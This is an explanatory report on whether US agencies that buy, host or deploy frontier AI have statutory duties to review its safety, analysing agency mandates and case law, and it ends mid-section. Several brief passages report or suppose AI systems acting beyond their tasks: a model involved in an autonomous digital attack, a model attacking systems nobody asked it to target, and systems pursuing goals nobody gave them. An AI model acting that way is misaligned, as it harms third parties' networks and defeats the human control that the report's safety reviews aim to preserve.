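# Mandates and safety review for government agencies that buy or host frontier AI

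## What is an agency mandate, and which agencies buy or host frontier AI?

A government agency has only the powers that the law gives it. In the United States, Congress creates most agencies by statute, which sets out the agency's powers, duties and, usually, purpose. Together, these make up its mandate. Congress wrote most mandates without AI in mind, but agencies now buy and run frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models and the systems that companies build on them. It is often unclear whether an older mandate requires anyone to check that such a system is safe.

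The General Services Administration (GSA) runs purchasing contracts that agencies across the government use. Its purpose clause, the part of a statute that defines what an agency or programme is for, dates from 1949. The U.S. Code's *Title 40—Public Buildings, Property, and Works* still defines that purpose as providing "an economical and efficient system" for procurement, surplus property and records. In a March 2025 executive order, which the website CustomsMobile reprints, President Trump called for GSA to return to this "original purpose".

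On 10 September 2026 GSA announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI under which agencies would pay half price for what they use from 1 October, with no minimum order. The offer includes GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Nine days earlier, OpenAI had rated Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines that level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how the company strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions before the release.

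GSA's announcement covers price, ordering, training and the protection of government data, but doesn't mention the Critical rating. Officials there may well have asked about the rating, since a press release is a poor record of what a buyer considered. The purpose clause doesn't settle whether they were required to ask. One official could argue that buying a model able to attack networks is a false economy, and another that GSA is responsible for price and the agency using the model is responsible for safety. A clearer duty would have to come from another rule, and several kinds of rule could supply one.

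### How an agency's duties rank

The main instruments, from strongest to weakest, are these. (OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that issues management rules to agencies.)

| Instrument | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto | Usually months to years |
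| Regulation | The agencies to which Congress gave rule-making power, normally after they publish a draft and take comments | Often a year or more |
| Executive order | The President alone | As little as a day |
| OMB memorandum | OMB, usually on the President's instructions | Weeks to months |
| Contract clause | The buying agency and the company together | Days for a single contract, months for a standard clause |

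Where two of these conflict, the higher one normally wins. On 29 September 2026, for example, the President ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order covers only non-statutory material such as websites and policy documents, MeriTalk reported, and agencies need not revise existing regulations or contracts. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that only Congress can change the statutory definition of AI. The President could only direct his science adviser to draft a proposed new definition within 60 days.

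The difference in speed matters a great deal for AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 94 government-wide AI requirements as of July 2025. These came from five statutes, six executive orders and three guidance documents, so the President or OMB could replace nine of the fourteen sources without a vote in Congress. Both have used this power. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's October 2023 order on safe AI, which held over 100 requirements for agencies. OMB replaced its March 2024 memorandum on using AI after thirteen months, and its September 2024 memorandum on buying AI after seven. The AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 stayed on GAO's list throughout. Congress had passed both as parts of much larger bills, one on spending and one on defence.

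Presidents can also set short deadlines for other bodies. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, the President gave the Committee on National Security Systems 30 days to act on the cyber defence of the government's intelligence and military systems (Federal Register, 2026).

Congress requires agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses, and OMB decides the format. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB considered it impracticable for agencies to list every use of off-the-shelf commercial AI. The statute prevented OMB from dropping those uses altogether, so it let agencies certify them in consolidated form. A future OMB could reduce the inventory further, but only Congress could abolish it.

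The parts that OMB does control can still affect which systems get a review. The Biden administration required agencies to flag AI that would "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. The Trump administration narrowed this to high-impact AI, where the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compared agency inventories from before and after the change, matching over 1,000 uses by agency and name. Of the uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Eight uses moved the other way. Most labels survived, but the new wording was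 enough to take some law-enforcement tools out of the stricter category.

Contract clauses rank lowest because they bind only the parties and cannot override the law above them. But they can be far more specific than a statute, even naming a particular model or test. Agreeing on a clause is slow when GSA wants the same wording everywhere. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected even after GSA had rewritten its AI clause. One concern was that the clause might exclude open-source AI.

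### Buying, hosting and deploying

An agency buys frontier AI when it pays for access or a licence. The model usually stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers. GSA began offering ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, in August 2025, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. The newest purchase deal, dated 27 October 2026, takes 40% off the price of using Anthropic's Claude models, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. GSA said its whole discount programme had saved over $1.8 billion, about $1.6 billion of that from AI. Savings are the measure one would expect GSA to use, given its purpose clause. GSA negotiates the terms of these deals, and other agencies place the orders.

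Hosting means running a model, or holding its weights, on computers or land that the agency controls. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who obtains them can run the model with the right hardware. The energy department has the best-known project here. Under the Genesis Mission, which the President launched in November 2025, the department is to build an AI platform for scientific experiments that draws on the supercomputers of its national laboratories, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). An agency that holds a frontier model's weights takes on a job that a mere customer never has, which is to keep them from being stolen. (What review applies to laboratories that run frontier models is a separate matter from what applies to their software purchases.)

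Deploying a model means using it for the agency's own tasks or in a service for the public. America.gov, a portal that the President unveiled on 29 September 2026, uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer people's questions about government services. MeriTalk reported that the administration plans to add transactions such as passport renewal and Medicare enrolment later in the year.

An agency can do one of these without the others. According to OpenAI, Lawrence Livermore, an energy department laboratory, used ChatGPT to speed up a preliminary fusion-research model, which it could do without holding any weights. Other arrangements are harder to classify. GSA runs a shared platform for AI models, USAi, for which other agencies pay a fee plus the cost of what they use. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* a GSA official says his agency handles acquisition and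 testing so that other teams "can just rapidly turn the key". This probably saves months of duplicated work, but each side can easily assume that the other has thought about safety. GSA chooses the models before the customer agency arrives, and it cannot test for uses that the customer hasn't invented yet.

Several other bodies come up repeatedly in this area:

- The defence department buys AI on a large scale and can go its own way. The defence secretary may exempt the department from GSA's purchasing actions on national security grounds, under a provision in the U.S. Code (2011). The department gives its staff access to commercial models through a platform called GenAI.mil, where ChatGPT was due in early July 2026, according to Kelley and Konkel (2026), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*.
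- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the defence department, gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps to protect national security systems.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the commerce department, develops technical standards and a risk management framework for AI. It is mainly a source of methods that other agencies can adopt.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the homeland security department, helps to defend civilian government networks.

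### How much AI the government uses

OMB's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 uses a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half, 1,818, were in pilot or full use, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses, 12.3% of the total. It put the year's growth at 69% rather than 105%, apparently because it started from a higher figure for 2024 (its percentages imply roughly 2,130 uses). It also counted 41 agencies rather than 56. Growth was fast on either count, but the exact rate is uncertain.

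The inventory is a weak guide to frontier AI because it mixes chatbots with text recognition and older kinds of data analysis. OMB also exempted the defence department from the reporting, and an agency's use of an off-the-shelf product may appear only in the consolidated part. The companies' own figures are more directly relevant, though less neutral. OpenAI said in September 2026 that over one million government employees had access to ChatGPT, which is different from the number who use it. Anthropic estimated in October that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude.

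### What "safety" can mean

People who disagree about whether an agency checked an AI system's safety may have different harms in mind. Suppose a benefits office starts using Astra on its claims.

The office might worry about harm to the people its decisions affect. A claimant could lose a pension because the model misread a file, and might have no good way to appeal. OMB's rules on high-impact AI deal mostly with this sort of harm. Agencies already use AI in areas where such harm could occur. Brookings counted 17 reported uses at the Social Security Administration that support services and benefits, and 170 at the Department of Justice that support law enforcement. But more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires.

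Its technology staff would more likely ask about reliability and security, including whether the system does what it should, keeps claimants' data private and resists intruders. The government's FedRAMP programme addresses security by authorising cloud services for federal use. Security also includes protecting the model itself. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed national security agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

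Dangerous capability and loss of human control are a separate concern. In the wrong hands or on its own initiative, the model could harm people and systems unconnected to the benefits office. Astra's Critical rating is about this risk. A system could handle every claim correctly on a well-defended server and still be able to break into other networks.

An agency can establish that an AI service is secure and still learn little about the model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work in the summer of 2026 through a FedRAMP-authorised version of ChatGPT. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that this was only weeks after one of the models had been involved in carrying out an autonomous digital attack. These facts are consistent because FedRAMP assesses whether the cloud service is secure enough for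 government data. The two concerns do overlap somewhat, since a model that attacks something nobody asked it to attack is also unreliable.

The government has had at least one clear chance to decide how agencies should handle a model whose main danger is its capability. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model after testers used it to find critical bugs that normally take the world's best hackers to find. On 14 April the federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia of OMB, emailed Cabinet departments that his office was setting up protections so they could begin using it, according to The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI*. He promised more information in the coming weeks, but two months later agency technology leaders still had no clear direction on how to get or use the model, according to people familiar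 with the matter cited in Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*. CISA received full access to a preview version in June, but the White House had not yet set clear parameters for how the agency could use it, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

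## Do these agencies' statutes mention safety?

Most officials who were waiting for White House guidance on Mythos would have found nothing about AI safety in their own agencies' statutes. Of the six agencies in the table below, only NIST has a mandate that mentions the safety of AI systems, and Congress mainly directed NIST to write voluntary guidance. The last column uses the three meanings of safety set out above: harm to the people a decision affects, reliability and security, and dangerous capability or loss of human control.

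| Agency | Provision | Operative words | Kind of AI safety they reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA | 40 U.S.C. 101 and 121 | "an economical and efficient system" for procurement; the President's policies "must be consistent with this subtitle" | None by name; reliability indirectly, as value for money |
| Energy department | 42 U.S.C. 7112(13) | "assuring public health and safety" | Possibly harm to the public from energy programmes |
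| NIST, general | 15 U.S.C. 271 and 272 | "improved product reliability and manufacturing processes, and public safety" | Reliability |
| NIST, AI | 15 U.S.C. 278h–1 | "safety and robustness of artificial intelligence systems" | All three to some degree, but only through research, standards and advice |
| Defence department | 50 U.S.C. 3002; 10 U.S.C. 113 | "a comprehensive program for the future security of the United States" | None by name |
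| NSA | 50 U.S.C. 3038(b) | "an effective unified organization for the conduct of signals intelligence activities" | None |
| CISA | 6 U.S.C. 652(c) | "lead cybersecurity and critical infrastructure security programs, operations, and associated policy" | Security, including defence against other people's dangerous systems |

These are the agencies' basic provisions. Congress sometimes adds specific AI duties elsewhere, for example in the yearly defence acts. It can also pass an overlay statute, which gives every agency the same duty, whatever its own statute provides.

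### How courts read a statement of purpose

Courts read broad words in a statute in light of the law around them, so the word "safety" alone doesn't settle much. The Supreme Court's best-known decision on this is *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976). The commission regulated electricity and natural gas companies under statutes that required it to serve the "public interest". The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and several other groups asked it to ban racial discrimination in employment at those companies. The commission said it had no power to do so.

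The Court agreed that the commission could not make such a rule. Ending discrimination was good for the public, but the Court held that "public interest" in a regulatory statute takes its meaning from the statute's purposes and is not a general licence to promote the public welfare. Here the main purpose was a plentiful supply of power and gas at reasonable prices. The commission could still consider discrimination where it affected prices. For example, if a company had to give back pay to workers it had discriminated against, the commission could keep that cost out of customers' bills.

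In a footnote, the Court distinguished the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated its licensees' employment practices. That commission had to ensure that programmes reflected the tastes and views of minority groups, so who worked at a broadcaster was relevant to the commission's work. The same value could therefore fall within one agency's mandate and largely outside another's.

A purpose clause also seldom creates a duty by itself. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Court considered a law under which the veterans' department "shall" reserve certain contracts for veteran-owned small businesses, for the purpose of meeting yearly contracting goals. The department argued that it could stop reserving contracts once it had met the goals. The Court unanimously disagreed, because the duty came from the operative sentence containing "shall" and the goals expressed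 what Congress hoped for.

There the stated purpose could not narrow a duty, so it would be odd if a stated purpose could create one where Congress had written no operative sentence. Someone who wants to show that an agency had to test a model therefore needs a provision that requires an action, and can then use the purpose clause to argue about how far that requirement goes.

### GSA and the energy department

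GSA's purpose clause has some useful material for a safety-minded official. The activities it covers include "inspection" and "setting specifications", according to the U.S. Code, so an official who writes a safety test into a purchase is doing a kind of work that Congress listed. But Congress listed it as part of an economical and efficient system. On the reasoning in *NAACP*, GSA has a good claim to consider the safety problems that cost the government money. A model that leaks claimants' data, or that agencies have to replace after six months, is more expensive than its price suggests. Damage to a stranger's network is harder to fit in. (The comparison is imperfect, since the power commission was regulating companies and GSA is a customer. Customers usually have more freedom to be choosy.)

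The word "safety" appears in the definitions next to GSA's purpose clause, where the "care and handling" of surplus property includes destroying property that is dangerous to public health or safety, or making it harmless. The definition doesn't extend to what the government buys.

GSA has a way to apply a safety rule across agencies if its purpose can support one. Section 121 of the same title of the U.S. Code lets GSA's head make regulations and requires the heads of other agencies to issue the orders they consider necessary to carry out those regulations. The President may also set purchasing policies that are consistent with the statute. How much safety policy that condition allows depends on how courts interpret a statute that doesn't mention safety.

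GSA's narrow purpose will matter more if the agency does more of the buying. In a March 2025 order, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code, President Trump objected to agencies buying common goods and services separately and sought to return that work to GSA. The order put yearly federal spending on these goods and services at about $490 billion. As AI subscriptions become a common purchase, GSA, whose stated aims are economy and efficiency, will presumably handle more of them.

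The energy department's founding act mentions safety, but in a purpose that is mostly about the environment. The U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of purpose* lists nineteen purposes for the act. The thirteenth covers building environmental protection into energy programmes, restoring and improving the environment, and "assuring public health and safety", in that order. Most of the others concern energy supply, conservation, research and prices.

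A 1974 law on energy research paired the same environmental goals with public health and safety, according to the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of policy and purpose*. Congress was probably thinking of pollution and nuclear reactors both then and in 1977, when it created the energy department.

One could argue that health and safety is a goal for everything the department does, because only the first part of the thirteenth purpose mentions "energy programs". The department also runs nuclear weapons programmes, which the eighteenth purpose covers, and a mistake there could endanger many people. Still, *NAACP* supports the narrower reading in most cases. An AI system that helps to run a power grid or a reactor fits fairly naturally within "energy programs". A general-purpose model that is good at hacking, and that a laboratory uses to summarise papers, probably doesn't. Even on the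 wider reading, the provision only states a purpose and doesn't require any particular test.

### The defence department, NSA and CISA

The defence department's closest thing to a purpose clause is the declaration at the start of the National Security Act of 1947, which refers to the country's future security. That wording can support almost any position on AI. One official could argue that the department must adopt the strongest models before its rivals do, and another that a model nobody can fully control threatens national security. The operative provision, Section 113 of Title 10, is clearer. It gives the defence secretary "authority, direction, and control" over the department, so the secretary can order a safety review, or relax one that Congress hasn't required, without a new statute.

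NSA's purpose is even less defined in statute. President Truman created the agency by secret memorandum in 1952, and the act Congress passed for it in 1959 dealt largely with staff and administration. A later provision requires the defence secretary to maintain an effective signals intelligence organisation through NSA. The agency's work closest to AI security is protecting national security systems. That role rests heavily on presidential directives, so a President could rewrite much of it without Congress.

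CISA's statute covers safety through the definition of critical infrastructure. Congress made the agency's director responsible for programmes that protect this infrastructure, which federal law defines as systems so vital that losing them would seriously damage national security, the economy, or public health or safety. (NIST's statute uses the same definition for its work on cyber risks, according to the U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024).) A model that could shut down a water system therefore falls within CISA's mandate, the only one of the three security mandates with a clear link to dangerous capability. But the link concerns attacks that CISA should help others to resist. The director's basic responsibilities don't include checking the models that CISA itself uses, even though a tool like Mythos could also do damage from inside the agency.

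### What Congress told NIST about AI

NIST's general purposes are mostly commercial. Congress rewrote them in 1988, when it renamed the National Bureau of Standards as NIST, to make American industry more competitive. Public safety comes last in the U.S. Code's list of things that NIST's measurements support. The word "safety" does not appear in any of the thirteen general functions that follow. One is still relevant because it has NIST develop methods for testing systems, including systems that the federal government uses.

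The section on AI, which Congress added in January 2021, goes much further. According to the U.S. Code, NIST "shall" support three things:

- a framework for reducing the risks of deploying AI;
- technical standards for trustworthy AI;
- standards for testing AI and its training data for bias.

Under the same section, NIST's director "may" support research and voluntary standards on safety and robustness, including security, control and resistance to attack, and may set up testbeds to study how AI systems fail. Much of the explicit safety work is therefore optional, but Congress required the risk framework to define safety as one aspect of trustworthiness.

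The word "control" comes closer than anything else in the table's clauses to the worry that people might lose control of an AI system. Congress didn't define it. A court might give it an ordinary engineering meaning because it appears in a list with "verification" and "validation", which are ordinary engineering terms.

In 2022 Congress strengthened the wording a little by adding a separate provision to the U.S. Code, under which NIST's director "shall continue" to support AI, including through standards that promote "safe and trustworthy" systems. This makes safety part of a mandatory duty, but the director could fulfill it with work on accuracy or privacy and do very little on dangerous capabilities.

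Congress gave these duties to NIST, so they don't bind a benefits office. The risk framework is voluntary, and Congress barred NIST from using it to require particular technology products or services. An office that bought Astra without consulting the framework would not violate NIST's statute, though it would violate a duty if some other rule required it to use NIST's methods.

### CAISI has no statute of its own

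The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the federal government's centre for testing frontier models. The commerce department set it up as the AI Safety Institute after President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, and renamed it in June 2025. It tests models mainly through voluntary agreements with their developers.

As of August 2025, NIST's chapter of the U.S. Code had no section establishing CAISI. Congress wrote the AI provisions of 2021 and 2022 before the centre existed, so they don't name it. A mention in a later act, perhaps as a body that another agency should consult, would help CAISI but would not give it powers of its own.

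CAISI does have NIST's general authority. The optional AI provisions cover safety research and testbeds. NIST may also make cooperative research agreements with companies, under the functions listed in the U.S. Code, and advise government on technical problems. Another provision lets NIST's director support AI "institutes", but this refers to a grant programme for research partnerships and is a poor fit for an in-house testing centre.

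This is probably enough to make CAISI's work lawful, but it doesn't make the centre secure. The commerce secretary removed "safety" from its name without a vote in Congress, and a future secretary could shrink or close it in the same way, within any limits Congress has written into spending laws. The AI section of NIST's statute authorised $64 million for fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million for 2025, and gave no figure for later years. Congress can still fund the work through its yearly spending bills, and NIST's duties don't expire with the authorisation. But CAISI has to compete for money each year without a statute that requires it to exist.

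NIST's general authority also doesn't let it force a company to hand over a model, or stop an agency from buying one that CAISI hasn't tested. The President has not asked for that power. In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Some members of Congress have proposed establishing CAISI by statute, which could protect it from being abolished even if testing stayed voluntary.

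### The definition of AI decides how far a duty reaches

Any duty to review "artificial intelligence" also depends on how the law defines the term. The main definition comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021. The U.S. Code defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition is broad enough to cover both Astra and a modest program that scores benefit claims for signs of fraud.

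Because the definition refers to human objectives, a lawyer could argue that it excludes a system pursuing a goal nobody gave it, which would exempt the behaviour that worries people most. A court would probably find the definition met as long as someone had given the system a task to start with.

Executive Order 14434, the September 2026 order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence", did not immediately change this scope. The new term means whatever the 2020 definition of AI already covers, including the fraud-scoring program, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The scope could change through the science adviser's proposed definition, which was due by 28 November 2026 and was supposed to reflect the abilities of today's frontier systems. The proposal was also supposed to address whether the new definition should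 modify, expand or replace the existing one, and which other statutes Congress would need to amend to match.

If Congress replaced the old definition throughout federal law with one built around frontier systems, agencies could lose the duty to list or review many simple tools that make important decisions. The new definition might well leave out the fraud-scoring program, for example, although a wrong score could make someone lose their pension. Congress could instead add the new term beside the old one, which would let it write extra duties for powerful models without losing any existing ones.

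The statutes use two definitions of AI. The 2020 act, which is also the source of NIST's AI section, uses the one that the order cites. The AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act, on which OMB's guidance and the agency inventories rest, use a definition from the defence act for fiscal year 2019. It includes systems that learn from data and systems that perform tasks in unpredictable conditions without much human oversight. Legislators were still using this definition in 2025, when an amendment to a House bill, published by the House Rules Committee, took its meaning of AI from the Advancing American AI Act. A bill that changed only the 2020 definition would therefore not affect most of the rules that agencies follow when they use AI.

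It is unclear whether the science adviser met the deadline. The order told him to send his proposal to the President but didn't require anyone to publish it. The President could also redefine "Super Intelligence" himself for the order's purposes, because the current meaning applies only until a later presidential action or an act of Congress replaces it.

Congress would have to pass any new statutory definition, and Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November 2026 elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Under the President's order, the government's existing chatbots are all "Super Intelligence", but some members on the left already use a much narrower meaning. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, bills that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in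 September 2026 would ban "artificial superintelligence", defined as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A statute that used the two terms carelessly could leave an agency unsure whether a rule covered all of its AI tools or none.

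## If the statute is silent, may or must the agency weigh safety?

When an agency's statute doesn't mention AI safety, US courts can read it as forbidding the agency to consider safety, leaving the choice to the agency, or requiring it to consider safety as part of a broader duty. Officials break the law if they rely on a forbidden factor or ignore a required one. If a factor is permitted, officials may consider it or not, and judges will rarely interfere if the officials give a sensible reason.

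Agencies may weigh safety in most decisions to buy AI. A benefits office, for example, can usually pay extra for a safer model if it plans the purchase properly. But a court is unlikely to make an office consider safety if it doesn't want to. Both conclusions rest on cases about subjects other than AI: river water, seatbelts, steelworkers' pensions and a pygmy owl.

Most of these cases involved the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets the general rules for suing federal agencies. Courts applying it set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law".

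### When "safety" leaves out a known danger

In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants, held hearings on a reactor at Vernon, Vermont, that would discharge heated cooling water into the Connecticut River. New Hampshire, Vermont and Massachusetts offered evidence that the heat would harm fish and reduce the river's capacity to absorb treated waste. The licensing board refused to admit the evidence because heat was outside the commission's jurisdiction.

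New Hampshire had a good argument from the text. In *The State of New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission*, Judge Coffin (1969) acknowledged that the Atomic Energy Act referred many times to the "health and safety of the public" without defining "health" or "safety", and that the plain meaning of those words would cover some of the alleged harm. He still ruled for the commission, "with regret", because Congress had been thinking only of radiation when it passed the act, the commission had always confined itself to radiation, and Congress had recently put off several bills that would have added heat to the commission's responsibilities.

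He didn't say that the commission would have broken the law by considering heat. But a matter outside an agency's jurisdiction is in practice a forbidden one, since the agency can't refuse a licence because of it. (Congress soon changed this with a new environmental statute, which a court enforced strictly against the same commission, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971).)

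Coffin's reasoning supports the narrower reading of the energy department's health and safety goal. But the commission was licensing a private company's reactor, and Coffin treated the government's own facilities differently. A 1966 executive order told agencies to consider water pollution early in planning each new federal installation, and told agency heads to review whether contractors should meet similar standards. The reactor's owner was neither a federal agency nor a contractor, so the order didn't help New Hampshire. An agency that buys or hosts a model is acting on its own behalf, so the 1969 decision is a weaker precedent against safety checks on government AI.

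### Ignoring an important part of the problem

An agency whose main job is safety has less freedom to ignore it. In 1977 the transport department ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect people who don't buckle up. The department's road safety agency estimated that such devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981 the agency cancelled the order. By then, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and occupants could easily detach most of them and leave them detached. The agency no longer expected enough benefit to justify a cost of about $1 billion.

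Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co*, held that the agency had not justified the cancellation. If detachable belts were the problem, it could have required airbags, but it had given that option no consideration at all. White's opinion contains the test that courts still use. An agency normally acts arbitrarily if it does any of the following:

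- relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of ...";
- gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence;
- reaches a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

Someone who wanted to force an agency to consider AI safety would rely on the second item. But what counts as "the problem" depends on the job Congress gave the agency. Congress had told the transport department to reduce deaths on the road, so a device that saved lives was plainly important. For GSA, safety failures that cost the government money are more clearly part of the problem than harm to outsiders is.

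White also held that an agency that cancels a rule must explain itself more fully than one that never made the rule. An agency that required safety tests by regulation and later dropped them would therefore have more to justify than one that had never required any. This gives a cautious agency lawyer a reason to keep safety tests out of formal regulations.

### The aims of other statutes

Congress has told NIST to work on AI safety, so one might argue that GSA must consider that aim too. The main obstacle to this argument is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. The LTV Corp* (1990).

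The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation is a government corporation that insures private pensions. In January 1987 it ended three underfunded pension plans at the bankrupt steelmaker LTV and became responsible for up to about $2.1 billion in benefits. LTV then negotiated new arrangements with its union that topped up the insurer's payments, leaving retired workers in nearly the same position as before. The insurer considered this an abuse of the insurance scheme and saw that the steel industry was recovering, so in September 1987 it ordered LTV to take the old plans back. LTV refused, and an appeals court sided with the company, partly because the insurer hadn't considered the aims of bankruptcy and labour law.

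The Supreme Court reversed. Congress had let the insurer restore a plan when this was "appropriate and consistent with its duties" under the pension statute, so the insurer was right to concentrate on pensions. The justices also doubted that the appeals court's approach could work as a general rule. Federal statutes contain so many policies that a challenger could nearly always find one an agency had not discussed, and a pension insurer has no expertise in labour law. GSA could make the same argument against anyone who cited NIST's statute.

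The other half of the decision is more useful to an official who wants to consider safety. LTV argued that the insurer couldn't object to the top-up arrangements, because Congress hadn't listed them as a reason for restoring a plan. The Court disagreed. If workers expected someone to make up their losses, they would resist less when an employer tried to end a plan. More plans would end and premiums would rise, and Congress had told the insurer to prevent both. So an agency may consider a factor its statute doesn't mention if it can show how that factor affects one of the statute's purposes. This strengthens GSA's claim that it may consider the safety problems that cost the government money.

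The justices also warned against drawing conclusions from bills that Congress considered but didn't pass. Such conclusions had been one of Coffin's main reasons in the reactor case. A court today would probably give less weight to the many AI safety bills that have failed.

Broad wording can occasionally turn a permitted factor into a required one. Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate certain power plant emissions if it found this "appropriate and necessary", and the agency made that finding without considering cost. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), five of the nine justices held that it had to consider cost, because a rule that does far more harm than good isn't appropriate in any ordinary sense. A safety advocate could similarly argue that a contract isn't "economical" if its likely damage exceeds its savings. This argument is reasonable when the agency knows of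 a serious risk to itself, but weaker when the harm falls on outsiders.

### A later duty on every agency

Congress could end the uncertainty with a statute that required every agency, on top of its existing duties, to make sure its AI is safe. Such a law still wouldn't cover every decision. In National Association of Home Builders v. Defenders of Wildlife (2007), a case about water pollution permits, the Supreme Court held that a similar duty in the Endangered Species Act applies only to actions over which an agency has discretion, and not to those a statute requires it to take.

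Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "shall approve" a state's request to run its own permit system unless the state fails to meet one of nine criteria. A year later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which requires every federal agency to "insure" that its actions are not likely to jeopardise a protected species. Arizona applied to run its own permit system in 2002. Regional wildlife officials feared that more permits would lead to more building on land used by the cactus ferruginous pygmy-owl. The EPA approved the transfer anyway, and the environmental group Defenders of Wildlife sued.

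The Supreme Court upheld the approval by five votes to four. In *National Association of Home Builders v. Defenders of Wildlife*, Justice Alito (2007) reasoned that protecting species would become a tenth criterion and so partly repeal the earlier law. Courts don't infer a repeal unless Congress makes its intention clear. The two wildlife agencies had already limited the species duty by regulation to actions with "discretionary Federal involvement or control". The majority accepted that limit because an agency can't guarantee that an action will be harmless when it has no power to refuse it.

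Even with this limit, a general duty has a lot of force. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Court protected a small fish by stopping the government from operating a nearly finished dam on which it had spent over $100 million. Alito later explained that the dam was discretionary because Congress had kept funding the agency that built it but had never ordered the agency to put it into operation.

Agencies nearly always have discretion over buying AI, since they can choose another product or none. A general AI safety duty would therefore apply to nearly all purchases, including those that Congress had funded but not required. It might not apply if a defence act ordered a department to deploy a particular system by a fixed date. A presidential order to adopt AI quickly wouldn't create the same exception, because the President can't cancel a duty that Congress has imposed.

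### Who decides what the silence means

Alito's opinion and the second half of the pension decision both relied on *Chevron*, a 1984 case under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The case concerned a rule that made herring fishermen pay for government-required observers on their boats, though the statute didn't mention such payments for their fishery. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means and may not defer to an agency merely because the text is ambiguous.

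The Court kept the results of older cases that had relied on *Chevron*, so the pension insurer's policy and Arizona's permit system are still lawful. Those cases are less certain precedents for AI. The presumption against implied repeals existed long before *Chevron*, and a court could apply it to a new AI statute without deferring to an agency. But the court might not accept an agency's own regulation limiting the duty, though the majority did in 2007.

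Agencies still have discretion where Congress gave it to them, and the Court mentioned statutes that use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Under such statutes, a judge decides how far the discretion extends, then checks that officials made a reasoned decision within those limits. An agency can no longer win by showing that its purpose clause is unclear, whether it reads the clause as covering dangerous capabilities or as excluding safety.

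Judges may still learn from an agency's view, particularly if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept it since. Few agency interpretations about AI will meet those conditions, because most of the statutes are decades old and the government's approach to AI has changed with each administration.

### The President's power over purchasing

Under the 1949 procurement statute, the President has broader power to set purchasing policy than any single buyer does. Presidents have used it for aims well beyond buying supplies cheaply, and courts disagree about how far it extends.

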